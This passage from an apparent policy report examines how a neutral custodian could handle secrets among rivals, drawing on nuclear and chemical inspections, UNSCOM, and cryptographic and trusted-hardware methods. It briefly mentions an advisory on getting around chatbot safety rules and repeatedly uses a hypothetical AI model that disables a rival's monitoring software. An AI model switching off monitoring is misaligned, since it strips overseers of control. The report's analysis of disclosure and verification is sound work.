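CERT/CC also handles flaws in AI products. The Software Engineering Institute set up a team for AI security incidents in November 2023. In April 2025, CERT/CC published an advisory on ways to get around the safety rules of chatbots from several competing companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's DeepSeek. Rival AI developers have therefore already received warnings about a shared weakness through an intermediary.

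Coordinated disclosure suits some AI flaws better than others. Like the bug in the image library, a bug in the software that loads a model can be fixed with a patch that everyone installs. But if users can talk a chatbot out of its safety rules, its developer may only be able to make this harder, not impossible. The developer may also deny that the behaviour is a flaw. A 45-day deadline puts less pressure on a company that can't be sure of having a fix in time however hard it works. If people have already downloaded the model, the developer can't make them replace their copies.

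The procedure is quite a good fit for the AI company whose model can switch off a rival's monitoring software, because the software's makers can probably fix the flaw. But everyone in a shared case can read the original report. CERT/CC could hide the company's name, but a description of what the model did might still identify the company, because few have models that capable. The company would have to remove those details before submitting the report, or persuade the coordinator to take them separately and pass on only the technical fault.

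## Who may work for the custodian, and who can refuse its inspectors?

Software vendors cannot veto the analysts CERT/CC hires, but an international inspector usually needs the permission of the state he is going to inspect. The state fears that he will tell his own government what he sees, and the custodian fears that the state will use that concern as an excuse to keep out the people most likely to catch it cheating.

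Calming both fears is hard because few countries train people in some of the skills inspectors need. An inspector who can tell from the pipes between enrichment machines that a plant could make bomb material probably learned to do so in a country that enriches uranium, and several of those countries are opponents of Iran.

### Rules for staff and rules for states

Article 100 of the United Nations Charter addresses the first fear. UN staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and governments promise not to try to influence them. The IAEA's Statute has a similar ban. A state that doubts these promises can also accept or refuse each inspector by name, a process called designation.

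Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, the Director General sends the state each proposed inspector's name, nationality, grade and qualifications. If the state objects, the IAEA has to propose someone else. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar procedure for inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), but its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* puts tighter limits on refusals.

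| | IAEA model agreement | IAEA Additional Protocol | Chemical weapons treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the state does not reply | No designation; the state should answer within 30 days | Acceptance after three months | Acceptance after 30 days |
| Objecting to an inspector later | At any time | At any time | At any time, but with effect only after 30 days |
| Objecting after notice of an inspection | No specific ban | No specific ban | Not allowed for that inspection |
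| If refusals obstruct the work | The Director General can refer the matter to the Board | The same | The Director-General must refer the matter to the Executive Council |

Under the chemical weapons treaty, a state cannot reject an inspector once it has been told that she is on a team about to arrive. The IAEA's notice of a routine inspection also names the inspectors, but its model agreement doesn't stop the state from objecting at that point. Neither system requires a state to give reasons, so an objection based on an honest fear of spying can look the same as one meant to keep out a good inspector.

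The chemical weapons treaty also regulates equipment, which proved as important as personnel during the inspections in Iraq in the 1990s. OPCW staff must keep approved devices in their custody and protect them from alteration. The inspected state can check the devices on arrival and reject any that lack the right papers.

### The borrowed inspectors of UNSCOM

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Many people expected the work to take no more than a year, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. Borrowing experts was the quickest way to start. Ewen Buchanan, a former UNSCOM official, recalls in a United Nations oral history that governments supplied and paid the professional staff, while the UN paid only support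 staff such as secretaries and travel clerks. France sent protective suits, Britain sent computers, and Germany provided helicopter support.

Iraq hid weapons and documents, so the inspectors had to investigate rather than just check its declarations, and they wanted to know how the concealment worked. The Iraqi security services that protected the weapons also protected President Saddam Hussein, so anyone who listened to their radios could learn about both.

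In 1996 and 1997, UNSCOM inspectors carried commercial equipment into Iraq and recorded the coded radio traffic of Saddam's innermost security forces. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that they had the recordings delivered by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. The monitoring continued intermittently for nearly three years. American officials said they gave the parts relevant to disarmament to UNSCOM's chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the United States kept other material for itself.

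Scott Ritter, an American inspector, resigned in August 1998, accusing the US government of holding back inspections, and soon afterwards disclosed that Israel had helped UNSCOM with intelligence. On 6 January 1999, The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Saddam's security services. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) described an operation to penetrate Iraqi intelligence and track Saddam's movements. The press reports also said the information had helped the United States choose targets for air strikes in December 1998.

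American officials admitted receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of the search for weapons, according to Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*. The officials denied any joint plan with UNSCOM to help overthrow Saddam, and Butler denied that his team had spied or helped others to spy. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), Kofi Annan's spokesman said that Annan had heard only rumours and that nobody on his staff could see classified American intelligence, although UNSCOM could. Annan therefore could not confirm or refute the charge.

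A second operation came to light in March. In 1996, American technicians had installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad office. The Washington Post reported that they had also hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer points out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that this operation, unlike the first, had nothing to do with banned weapons and that UNSCOM did not know about it. Annan, Butler and Butler's predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, said they had been unaware of it. A White House spokesman told CBS News, in *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not say whether UNSCOM had been told about the operation.

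The evidence for the first operation is stronger, because the American government confirmed much of it. The account of the second comes from unnamed officials and documents seen by one newspaper. If that account is accurate, the second operation is more worrying for a custodian, because UNSCOM did not know about it and so could not refuse it, whereas it could have refused to share its recordings in the first.

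The inspections had already ended before the disclosures. Iraq had banned American inspectors for a time, then stopped weapons inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the UN staff had left just before the December air strikes. But the disclosures made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Iraq had long accused it of working for foreign intelligence, and the accusation now had American confirmation. Russia called for the commission to be abolished.

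### What UNMOVIC changed

In March 1999, a UN Security Council panel led by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim recommended that the UN employ inspectors directly wherever possible, limit the use of government-paid staff, and buy its monitoring technology independently. In December the Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA, became its chairman.

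Blix's organisational plan (United Nations, 2000) put UNMOVIC's staff under Article 100 of the UN Charter and on UN salaries. UNMOVIC drew extra inspection experts from a list of people it had trained, and gave them UN contracts too. Blix had to personally approve any expert paid by a government. UNMOVIC's money came from Iraq's oil exports, according to its *Basic facts*, whereas UNSCOM had relied partly on donations from governments.

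The plan also let governments send intelligence to UNMOVIC, through the chairman or a single office, but they would get none back. The official in charge of that office could show sensitive material only to Blix and to people Blix named. This need-to-know rule was stricter than a general duty of confidentiality because it left few people who could pass anything on.

Information could still leak from UNMOVIC to governments despite the one-way rule, and paying inspectors a UN salary did not prevent this. UNMOVIC could talk to intelligence services to clarify what they had sent and to tell them what would interest it. If an inspector asked about deliveries to a particular factory, the service would learn that he suspected the factory. UNMOVIC also planned to use American U-2 and French Mirage reconnaissance planes, and the American and French governments could presumably see the pictures.

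### What independence cost

UNMOVIC began with much less experience. By April 2000, about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, and the rest had to compete for the new jobs. When inspections resumed in November 2002, three quarters of the roughly 270 inspectors had never worked in Iraq, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Inexperience marks team of inspectors*. Jonathan Tucker, a former UN inspector, told the newspaper that the signs of illicit weapons production could be very subtle.

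The British Iraq Inquiry found that UNMOVIC took until mid-December to approach full strength, with 100 inspectors, and that short contracts caused it to lose expertise. Many of the first visits were mainly to show inspectors the sites. Ekéus later criticised the decision to dissolve UNSCOM. In evidence quoted in the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, he called UNSCOM arguably the most successful inspection regime in the history of disarmament.

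Independence also made the United States less willing to share secrets. In *Weaknesses of UNMOVIC*, the U.S. Department of Defense complained that only one of the commission's top leaders was American and warned that this might discourage the sharing of sensitive intelligence. It predicted that having fewer Americans, Britons and other Europeans would make UNMOVIC more acceptable internationally but less effective. The department had an interest in keeping American influence, but its worry fits Carnegie and Carson's finding that states share more with organisations they trust to protect secrets.

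The results were better than the paper predicted. In 111 days, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new, and Iraq did not keep it out of any. Trevor Findlay writes in the Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* that UNMOVIC verified that Iraq had essentially disarmed. After the invasion, an American-led survey group searched for more than six times as long and did not overturn UNMOVIC's conclusions. The lack of timely American intelligence mattered less than it seemed to at the time, because the United States turned out to have no reliable information about hidden weapons.

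UNMOVIC's record doesn't prove that independent staff get better access. American troops were gathering near Iraq and the Security Council was united behind a threat of enforcement. That pressure probably did more to get the inspectors in than who paid them. UNMOVIC also inherited seven years of UNSCOM's files. An independent body starting without such files would have been hampered more by its inexperience.

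### Iran turns away the enrichment experts

On 16 September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors, having recently removed another. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Grossi (2023) said they were among the Agency's most experienced enrichment experts and that Iran had effectively removed about a third of the core group. He conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted the step but condemned it as disproportionate and unprecedented.

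Iran described its barring of IAEA inspectors as retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor. A diplomat in Vienna said Iran had removed every French and German member of the team, which already had no Americans or Britons, according to Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* (2023). The motive is hard to establish because a government that wanted to punish France and Germany would have barred much the same people as one that wanted fewer enrichment experts in its plants.

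An example with invented numbers shows why lawful refusals can do so much damage. Suppose three inspectors visit a plant where someone has altered the equipment. Each experienced inspector has a 50% chance of noticing and each newcomer a 20% chance, independently of the others.

| Team | Chance that someone notices |
|---|---|
| Three experienced inspectors | 88% |
| Two experienced, one newcomer | 80% |
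| One experienced, two newcomers | 68% |
| Three newcomers | 49% |

The team always has three accepted inspectors, so the state can say that it has never prevented an inspection. Each refusal has a modest effect, but three refusals cut the chance of detection almost in half. The Agency can train replacements, but it cannot easily teach them what a particular plant looked like five years ago, and the state can object to them too once they become skilled.

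Under the model agreement, the remedy for repeated refusals that impede inspections is political. The Director General can take the matter to the Board, which can consider "appropriate action". The agreement doesn't set a limit on refusals or specify how to measure lost skill. Reuters reported that Grossi called the loss a "very serious blow" in November 2023. But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* reports that the Board took no action against Iran at that month's meeting.

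A year later, Iran told Grossi that it would consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors. The Board then passed a resolution criticising Iran, and in February 2025 the Agency reported that Iran had not accepted the four. In August 2025, Iran rejected two more inspectors over the Fordow pages. By then the Agency couldn't visit the bombed plants, so the choice of inspectors mattered less.

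States should keep the right to refuse inspectors, because UNSCOM showed that a state can have good reason to fear them, but the rules should limit the damage refusals can do. Like the chemical weapons treaty, they could stop a state from removing any inspector once it has notice of an inspection. They could also require the state to accept a minimum number of specialists in each skill, not just a minimum number of people. The state could still turn away a particular French enrichment expert, but it would have to accept another enrichment expert in his place.

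### Removing the director

States that cannot choose a custodian's staff may still be able to remove the person who does. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first Director-General. Its members had reappointed him unanimously in 2000, a year before his first term ended. In early 2002, the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and demanded that he leave. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. Joining would have required Iraq to admit OPCW inspectors, which could have weakened the American case for war.

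In April 2002, a special conference of member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. He complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003, the tribunal set the decision aside and awarded him pay for the rest of his term and €50,000 in moral damages. It reasoned that international officials could not be independent if the states that appointed them could also dismiss them at will.

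The ruling was about how the members had dismissed Bustani, so it does not settle whether he had run the organisation badly or why Washington wanted him out. It came too late to protect the OPCW's independence at the time, since his successor had already been in office for a year. A large government lost little by removing a director this way. A custodian would be better protected if a tribunal had to review a dismissal before it took effect, and if no single member paid so much of the budget.

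### The dispute over Douma

Dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. The United States, Britain and France blamed a chemical attack by the Syrian government and bombed government sites a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the town. Syria and Russia said that rebels and rescue workers had staged the scene. Any OPCW finding would therefore embarrass some of the organisation's most powerful members.

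Its final report, in March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Inspectors had examined two gas cylinders, one on a roof and one on a bed below a hole in the ceiling. Outside engineers found the damage consistent with cylinders falling from a height.

Two OPCW employees who had worked on the case in Syria disagreed, and argued that managers had sidelined those who had been there. Brendan Whelan, a chemist, complained in June 2018 that managers had edited an interim report so heavily that it misrepresented the evidence. Among other things, he objected that they had cut a passage on whether the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine. Ian Henderson, an engineer, argued in an assessment that leaked in May 2019 that the cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from aircraft. In January 2020 he told a meeting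 of Security Council members that the final report contradicted what the team in Syria had understood.

The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, replied that Henderson had assisted the mission but had never been a member of it, and that Whelan had left before most of the analysis took place. Investigators whom Arias appointed concluded that both had breached confidentiality. Arias said they were not whistleblowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. The OPCW also said that Henderson's assessment pointed towards who was responsible, which the fact-finding mission had no mandate to determine.

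In January 2023, a separate OPCW team with that mandate reported reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team had identified. Syria and Russia rejected this too. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, medical workers from Douma told the news agency AFP that officials had pressured them into denying that there had been a chemical attack.

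The evidence as a whole favours the OPCW's conclusion. Henderson's analysis dealt with one part of it, and later engineering work that considered the possibility of staging reached the opposite conclusion to his. But the final report did not tell readers that an engineer on the staff disagreed, or why the mission had set his analysis aside. They learned this from a leak, which made an ordinary technical disagreement look like a cover-up. Publishing a summary of the dissent, with a reply, would have given critics much less material without naming any witness.

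The case also shows the limits of screening staff by nationality. Henderson is South African and Whelan is Irish, so a rule against hiring people from countries involved in the war would not have excluded either of them.

### The car outside the headquarters

Four Russian military intelligence officers arrived in the Netherlands on diplomatic passports while the OPCW was preparing to send its team to Douma. They parked a hired car next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with an antenna and other equipment in the boot for hacking the building's wireless network. Dutch intelligence stopped them on 13 April 2018 and expelled them, and the Dutch government made the case public in October. Russia denied spying and called the trip routine.

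The OPCW had just analysed the nerve agent that poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English town of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, so Moscow had reason to want the OPCW's files on that case as well as those on Douma. Russia was a member of the OPCW with a seat on its Executive Council, and the organisation employed Russian nationals. If the Dutch account is right, this access was not enough for Moscow. The attempt did not depend on recruiting anyone inside, so even a loyal staff could not have prevented it. The host country's intelligence service stopped it, but relying on one state's intelligence service for protection is awkward for a neutral body.

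### Permanent staff, loans and mixed teams

A custodian can employ its own staff or borrow experts from governments (called secondment). In either case, it can mix nationalities within each team.

| | Independence | Skill | Risk of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | Highest, because their pay and careers don't depend on a government | Know the files and sites well, but may fall behind current practice | Few people have access, but each sees a great deal over the years |
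| Seconded experts | Lowest, because they expect to return to the government that pays them | Quickest way to obtain rare and current skills | High, because they take home what they remember |
| Mixed-nationality teams | Members can check one another for bias | Good if the custodian chooses by skill first and passport second | Higher with each extra government that might have an informant |

Mixed teams protect accuracy better than they protect secrecy. If an inspector from one side tries to soften a finding, a colleague from the other side can object. But suppose, for illustration, that each government has a 2% chance of having an informant on the team. The risk of a leak is then 2% with members from one country and about 15% with members from eight. UNSCOM had help from more than 40 countries, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999), and one of them still used UNSCOM for its own purposes.

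Permanent staff can be pressured too. An employee with a UN contract may still hope for a government job later, or have family at home whom the government can threaten. The OPCW normally limits its staff to seven years, which keeps their skills current and prevents anyone from gaining too much power within the organization. But the limit also means that people who know the OPCW's secrets regularly leave and look for work, and that inspectors leave just as they become most useful.

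The best arrangement depends on what the custodian's experts have to see. Permanent employees should handle raw reports and the names of originators, because a leak there does the most damage and the work benefits from long experience. Borrowed experts are better suited to narrow technical questions, such as whether a sample contains a nerve agent or, for an AI custodian, whether a described software fault is real, because they can often answer without learning where the material came from. The OPCW already sends its samples to outside laboratories under code numbers, so national experts can test them without knowing whose they are.

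## Can cryptography or trusted hardware replace a human custodian?

Even a custodian that chooses its staff carefully has to let some of them read the secrets. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have developed methods that let rivals calculate a shared result from their secret numbers without anyone seeing another's number. Physicists have tested a related idea for checking nuclear warheads, and chip makers sell processors designed to keep data secret even from the computer's owner. These methods suit questions that the rivals can write down in advance, but a custodian often has to deal with questions that nobody thought of until a report arrived.

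### Adding up numbers that nobody sees

Suppose three AI laboratories had 4, 7 and 2 serious incidents last year. They want to know the total, but none will tell the others its count. They can use secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that lets parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs.

Each laboratory splits its count into three shares, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. They add modulo 100, which means they keep only the last two digits of a sum. Laboratory A, with 4 incidents, picks two shares at random, 61 and 88. Its third share must be 55, because the three shares then add up to 204, which becomes 4. B and C split their counts in the same way.

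| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's count, 4 | 61 | 88 | 55 |
| B's count, 7 | 23 | 40 | 44 |
| C's count, 2 | 70 | 19 | 13 |
| Sum, last two digits | 54 | 47 | 12 |

Each laboratory adds up the shares it holds and announces only the sum. The three sums make 113, so the total is 13.

A holds one share of B's count, the 23. The count could be any number from 0 to 99, depending on B's other two shares, so A learns nothing from the 23 alone. The announced sums don't help, because each mixes B's shares with C's. A learns nothing beyond what the total reveals, even with unlimited computing power, because the protection comes from the random numbers and not from a hard mathematical problem.

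The method keeps the counts secret only if the parties don't pool their shares. With three laboratories this hardly matters, since any two could find the third's count by subtracting their own from the total. It matters more when many companies send their shares to a few computers. If 50 companies use three computers, the three operators together can reconstruct all 50 counts.

The simplest versions also assume that participants are "semi-honest", meaning that they follow the steps even if they are curious about the data. If C announced 2 instead of 12, the others would calculate a total of 3, and only C would know to add the missing 10. More elaborate versions include checks that expose a false announcement, but they require more computing. Every check would still pass if B had entered 3 incidents instead of 7, because the shares would add up correctly to the false number.

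### The Boston pay study

Boston officials wanted to measure the gap between men's and women's pay from employers' payrolls. Employers promised to help but worried about the legal and commercial risks of sharing the data. According to *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024), the organisers approached possible custodians, but none would take the job because they feared that holding the payrolls would expose the companies and themselves to lawsuits. Boston University then proposed secure multiparty computation, which took the place of a human custodian.

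Each company adds huge random numbers to its pay totals, according to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*. It sends the disguised totals to the university and the random numbers to a separate organisation, which adds up the random numbers from all the companies and sends the university only their sum. The university adds up the disguised totals and subtracts that sum to get the combined pay.

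The first report, in 2016, covered 69 companies and 112,600 employees. By 2021 there were 134 companies with 156,000 employees and $17.4 billion in annual wages (Boston Women's Workforce Council, *Gender and Racial Wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers*). In 2023 the study found that the gap in base pay had narrowed from 30 to 21 cents on the dollar (Wojtanik, 2023, *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline*). Massachusetts has since chosen the university to build a similar statewide system, and a new state law requires employers with 100 or more workers to submit pay data.

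The companies still have to trust the university and the council, which runs the study, because the two could in theory combine what they hold and recover a company's payroll. Himmelsbach and colleagues say they would never do so, because both depend on their reputations and would risk legal liability. This is an ordinary promise of confidentiality, except that two organisations would have to break it. If each had an independent 10% chance of leaking its half, the chance of both leaking would be 1%. The real improvement is probably smaller, because the two work closely together and one court could order both to hand over whatever they had kept.

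The study took two years to get running, partly because the university had to win over businesses that had never heard of the method. The university chose a semi-honest version because it was easier to explain. An easily understood protocol with a known weakness may attract more data than a stronger one that only specialists can follow.

The Boston system also shows how rigid such calculations are. The university writes the code for each question before companies start submitting data, and nobody can change the questions during a session, which usually lasts two weeks. A company that notices a mistake can resubmit its spreadsheet, but nobody else can look at it to catch errors such as a misplaced decimal point.

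The designers also recommended at least five participants, according to *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (2022), which studies what an exact average reveals. An AI incident scheme might barely reach that number if only the companies with the most advanced models took part.

### Warning satellites without revealing their orbits

Secure computation can do more than add numbers. In Denmark in 2008, three computers calculated the market price for rights to grow sugar beet from some 2,400 bids without decrypting them, according to Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008). Warning two satellite operators of a collision when neither will say exactly where its satellite is is a harder problem, and closer to the one a custodian faces.

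Scientific American reports that in 2010 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked teams of cryptographers to work on a way for satellite operators to calculate the risk of a collision without revealing their orbits. Each operator enters its satellite's orbit into its own software. The programs exchange messages that reveal nothing about the orbits, and both operators learn the probability of a collision. The rules for the messages are public, so each operator can write its own program and doesn't have to trust the other's.

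Calculating the risk of a satellite collision is far more demanding than adding incident counts, because it involves fractions, exponentials and very small probabilities. *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis* (Kamm and Willemson, 2013) presents the necessary arithmetic and reports that the calculation is feasible. *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (Hemenway, Lu and colleagues, 2016) presents a more precise version. At the German Aerospace Center, Lage, Hörmann and colleagues (2025) instead used fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it.

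These are research designs rather than a working warning service. An operator could abuse such a service by entering a thousand imaginary satellites, since the ones that triggered warnings would show roughly where a rival's real satellite was. Someone would have to limit the number of queries or check that each satellite exists. Outsiders can check for satellites with telescopes and radar, but they have no comparable way to check whether an AI incident happened.

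The operators also have to decide how to respond to a warning. At least one satellite has to move, which uses fuel, and if both operators move theirs without talking to each other, the satellites could still collide.

### Comparing warheads without seeing them

A treaty requiring countries to dismantle warheads would need inspectors to confirm that each warhead was real. But a detailed measurement could reveal how to build one, and nuclear-armed states won't share that information with anyone, including the IAEA.

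An information barrier is a sealed device that measures an object and shows only a result, such as a green or red light. It can check whether the object has a certain property, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or whether it matches a template, which is a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative but never put them into use.

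Both sides have to trust the box. The inspected state fears that it secretly records the design, and the inspectors fear that it shows a green light whatever it measures. Each therefore wants to be the last to examine it. They can reduce both risks by having several identical boxes built and letting the inspectors choose one at random to use and another to take apart, but a well-hidden fault in a chip could still go undetected.

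Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way around this in *Nature* in 2014. Their method borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. No device records the secret measurement, so a rigged device would have nothing to leak.

A machine fires neutrons through the warhead at an array of detectors behind it. Dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. But before the test, the inspected state secretly preloads each detector with the count needed to cancel out that picture. In an example with invented numbers, a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector and 550 to another. The state preloads them with 700 and 450, so both read about 1,000 after the test. If the warhead is genuine, all the other detectors also read about 1,000, and the inspectors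 see a blank image.

If someone has replaced the dense material with something lighter, 400 neutrons might reach the first detector instead of 300, raising its count from 1,000 to 1,100. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is typically about 32, so a difference of 100 would stand out.

A cheating state might preload that detector with 600 to hide the fake. To prevent this, the protocol requires the state to prepare two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the template warhead and which goes behind the one under test. If their choice is the reverse of what the state planned, the template gives 900 and the fake gives 1,100. The state has at most a 50% chance of escaping detection in each test, and less than a 0.1% chance over ten tests.

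Goldston, Glaser and other physicists tested the method on arrangements of metal cubes. They reported in *Nature Communications* in 2016 that it could confirm two objects matched without revealing their shape or composition. The detectors were not electronic, so tampering could not be hidden in detector electronics. In 2018, physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published an experiment with a different method. It uses a beam of high-energy photons to identify particular isotopes, and a foil of secret composition to disguise the signal. The method distinguished stand-ins for real warheads from fakes in a realistic measurement time, but neither experiment used an actual warhead.

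Even a perfect version can show only that two objects are the same. If the template is a fake, every matching fake passes. Inspectors might deal with this by picking the template at random from missiles on active duty, which a state would be unlikely to arm with dummies. That requires human access and an argument about the state's incentives, in addition to the physics.

### Chips that sign for the program they ran

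Trusted hardware is a chip that runs a known program in isolation and produces signed evidence, called attestation, showing which program it ran. Unlike the warhead method, it can handle long, complicated inputs, such as written incident reports.

Suppose rival AI companies agree on a program that reads their reports and issues a warning only if two of them describe the same fault. An auditor checks the code and publishes its digital fingerprint, a short number that changes if anybody alters the program. A trusted chip loads the program, calculates the fingerprint and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Each company checks the signature and confirms that the chip's fingerprint matches the published one. It then sends its report, encrypted so that in principle only the program can read it.

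| Who the companies have to trust | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The chip maker | It could keep copies of the keys or build in a hidden weakness, perhaps on its government's orders |
| The host, which has the computer in its building | It could tamper with the machine or switch it off |
| The auditor | It could miss a flaw that makes the program reveal what it reads |

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that made the host look like a serious weak point. Using equipment that cost no more than about $1,000, they put a device between a server's processor and its memory and got around protections in Intel and AMD processors. In the worst cases, they obtained attestation keys, which let them fake evidence that a machine was running the agreed program. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed the products to withstand this kind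 of physical attack.

An attacker still needs access to the machine, so these results matter much less to a company that keeps its server in a building it trusts. But neither of two rivals would want the computer on the other's premises, so they would need a neutral host with guards, cameras and seals. Trusted hardware would then replace the people who read the reports, but not the guards. That would still be an improvement, because guards who never see the reports can't reveal what they say.

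### How ready are the tools for AI agreements?

Researchers have proposed using similar tools to verify agreements between states about AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a state uses thousands of advanced chips. Three rely on technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like electricity use. The others rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff.

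A hypothetical laboratory has 5,000 chips, which give it 3.6 million chip-hours in a month. It says it spent 3.5 million of them training one model. A secure computer reruns randomly chosen parts of that work to see whether the results match, and power meters show how busy the chips were. If both checks support the laboratory's claim, the inspectors learn that only 100,000 chip-hours remain for undeclared work, without taking away the model.

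The technology isn't ready to replace a human custodian. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical methods until research makes substantial progress, partly because a state may not trust a foreign supplier's chips. The methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to cheat.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most of the approaches they examined need years of research, and that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded state. They are more hopeful about a tamper-resistant processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks what it does. They write that one version could probably be ready for testing in under two years. In the meantime, they suggest, physical inspections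 can often substitute for the missing technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras, much as the IAEA does to monitor uranium.

Rivals could build the tools together, so that neither has to trust a device the other made alone. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider verification one of the more suitable subjects for joint research. They point to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War. The Open Skies Treaty, which allows members to fly over one another's territory, addresses distrust of equipment by letting the observed country inspect the aircraft's sensors before the flight or supply its own plane.

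These proposals are for checking compliance with known rules, but an incident custodian could borrow from them. For example, the company whose model can switch off a rival's monitoring software could load the model and the software into trusted hardware and run a test that both sides had approved. The test might show that the model disabled the software in 8 of 10 attempts. The custodian could then confirm the warning without holding the model, provided that the company had used the real model and somebody had thought of a suitable test.

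### The weaknesses that AI companies found in 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptographic methods that secure communication on the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding the details. A government statement that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, published on 2 December describes no "immediate and widespread threat" but urges industry to upgrade quickly.

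Neither statement names the affected methods. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the accompanying guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which web browsers and phones use constantly, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) cautions that the agency usually recommends only one method of each type, so a method missing from its list isn't necessarily insecure. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was broken. Cryptographers sometimes call a method broken if any attack on it is faster than expected, even one that nobody could carry out in practice.

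Anthropic says the findings don't affect the new post-quantum standards, which should resist future quantum computers. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, also says it remains confident in the standards, although Soghoian notes that NIST's statement seems to refer to separate research that Anthropic had published. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

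These weaknesses don't undermine the secret-sharing sum, which relies on random numbers, but the laboratories have to send their shares over the internet. An eavesdropper who recorded all the encrypted traffic and later broke the encryption would have 23 and 44, the two shares that B sent. The third never left B's building, but the eavesdropper could calculate it from B's announced sum and the shares B received, as 47 − 88 − 19 = −60, or 40 modulo 100. The three shares add up to B's count of 7, modulo 100.

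Attestation could be more vulnerable, because its evidence is a signature. Intel's attestation system uses P-256 signatures, so an attacker who could forge them could fake the evidence without touching the machine. A human custodian has similar problems, since its staff also send encrypted messages and log in to encrypted archives. However, it can keep its most sensitive papers in a safe, whereas a calculation between distant computers has to use the network.

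### Truth, surprise and who needs to know

A calculation that hides its inputs also hides signs that they were forged. The IAEA exposed the Niger letters as forgeries because its staff could see a wrong signature and an outdated letterhead. A program that compared encrypted claims from several governments would have counted the letters as another report of the same sale.

If a sensor or computer signs its records as it makes them, a secure calculation can reject any record without a valid signature. An AI company could then prove that a log came from a particular machine and that nobody had edited it. It would be much harder to prove that the company had handed over all its logs, or that the machine's records covered the part of the system that failed, so a company could still hide an accident by leaving it out of what it submits.

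The companies also have to agree on the calculation before they know what will go wrong. To find faults they share, each could choose from a list of 50 types, with only the matches revealed. This would work for faults on the list, but model behavior nobody had seen before would end up under "other", where the calculation could miss two reports of the same danger or match reports of different ones.

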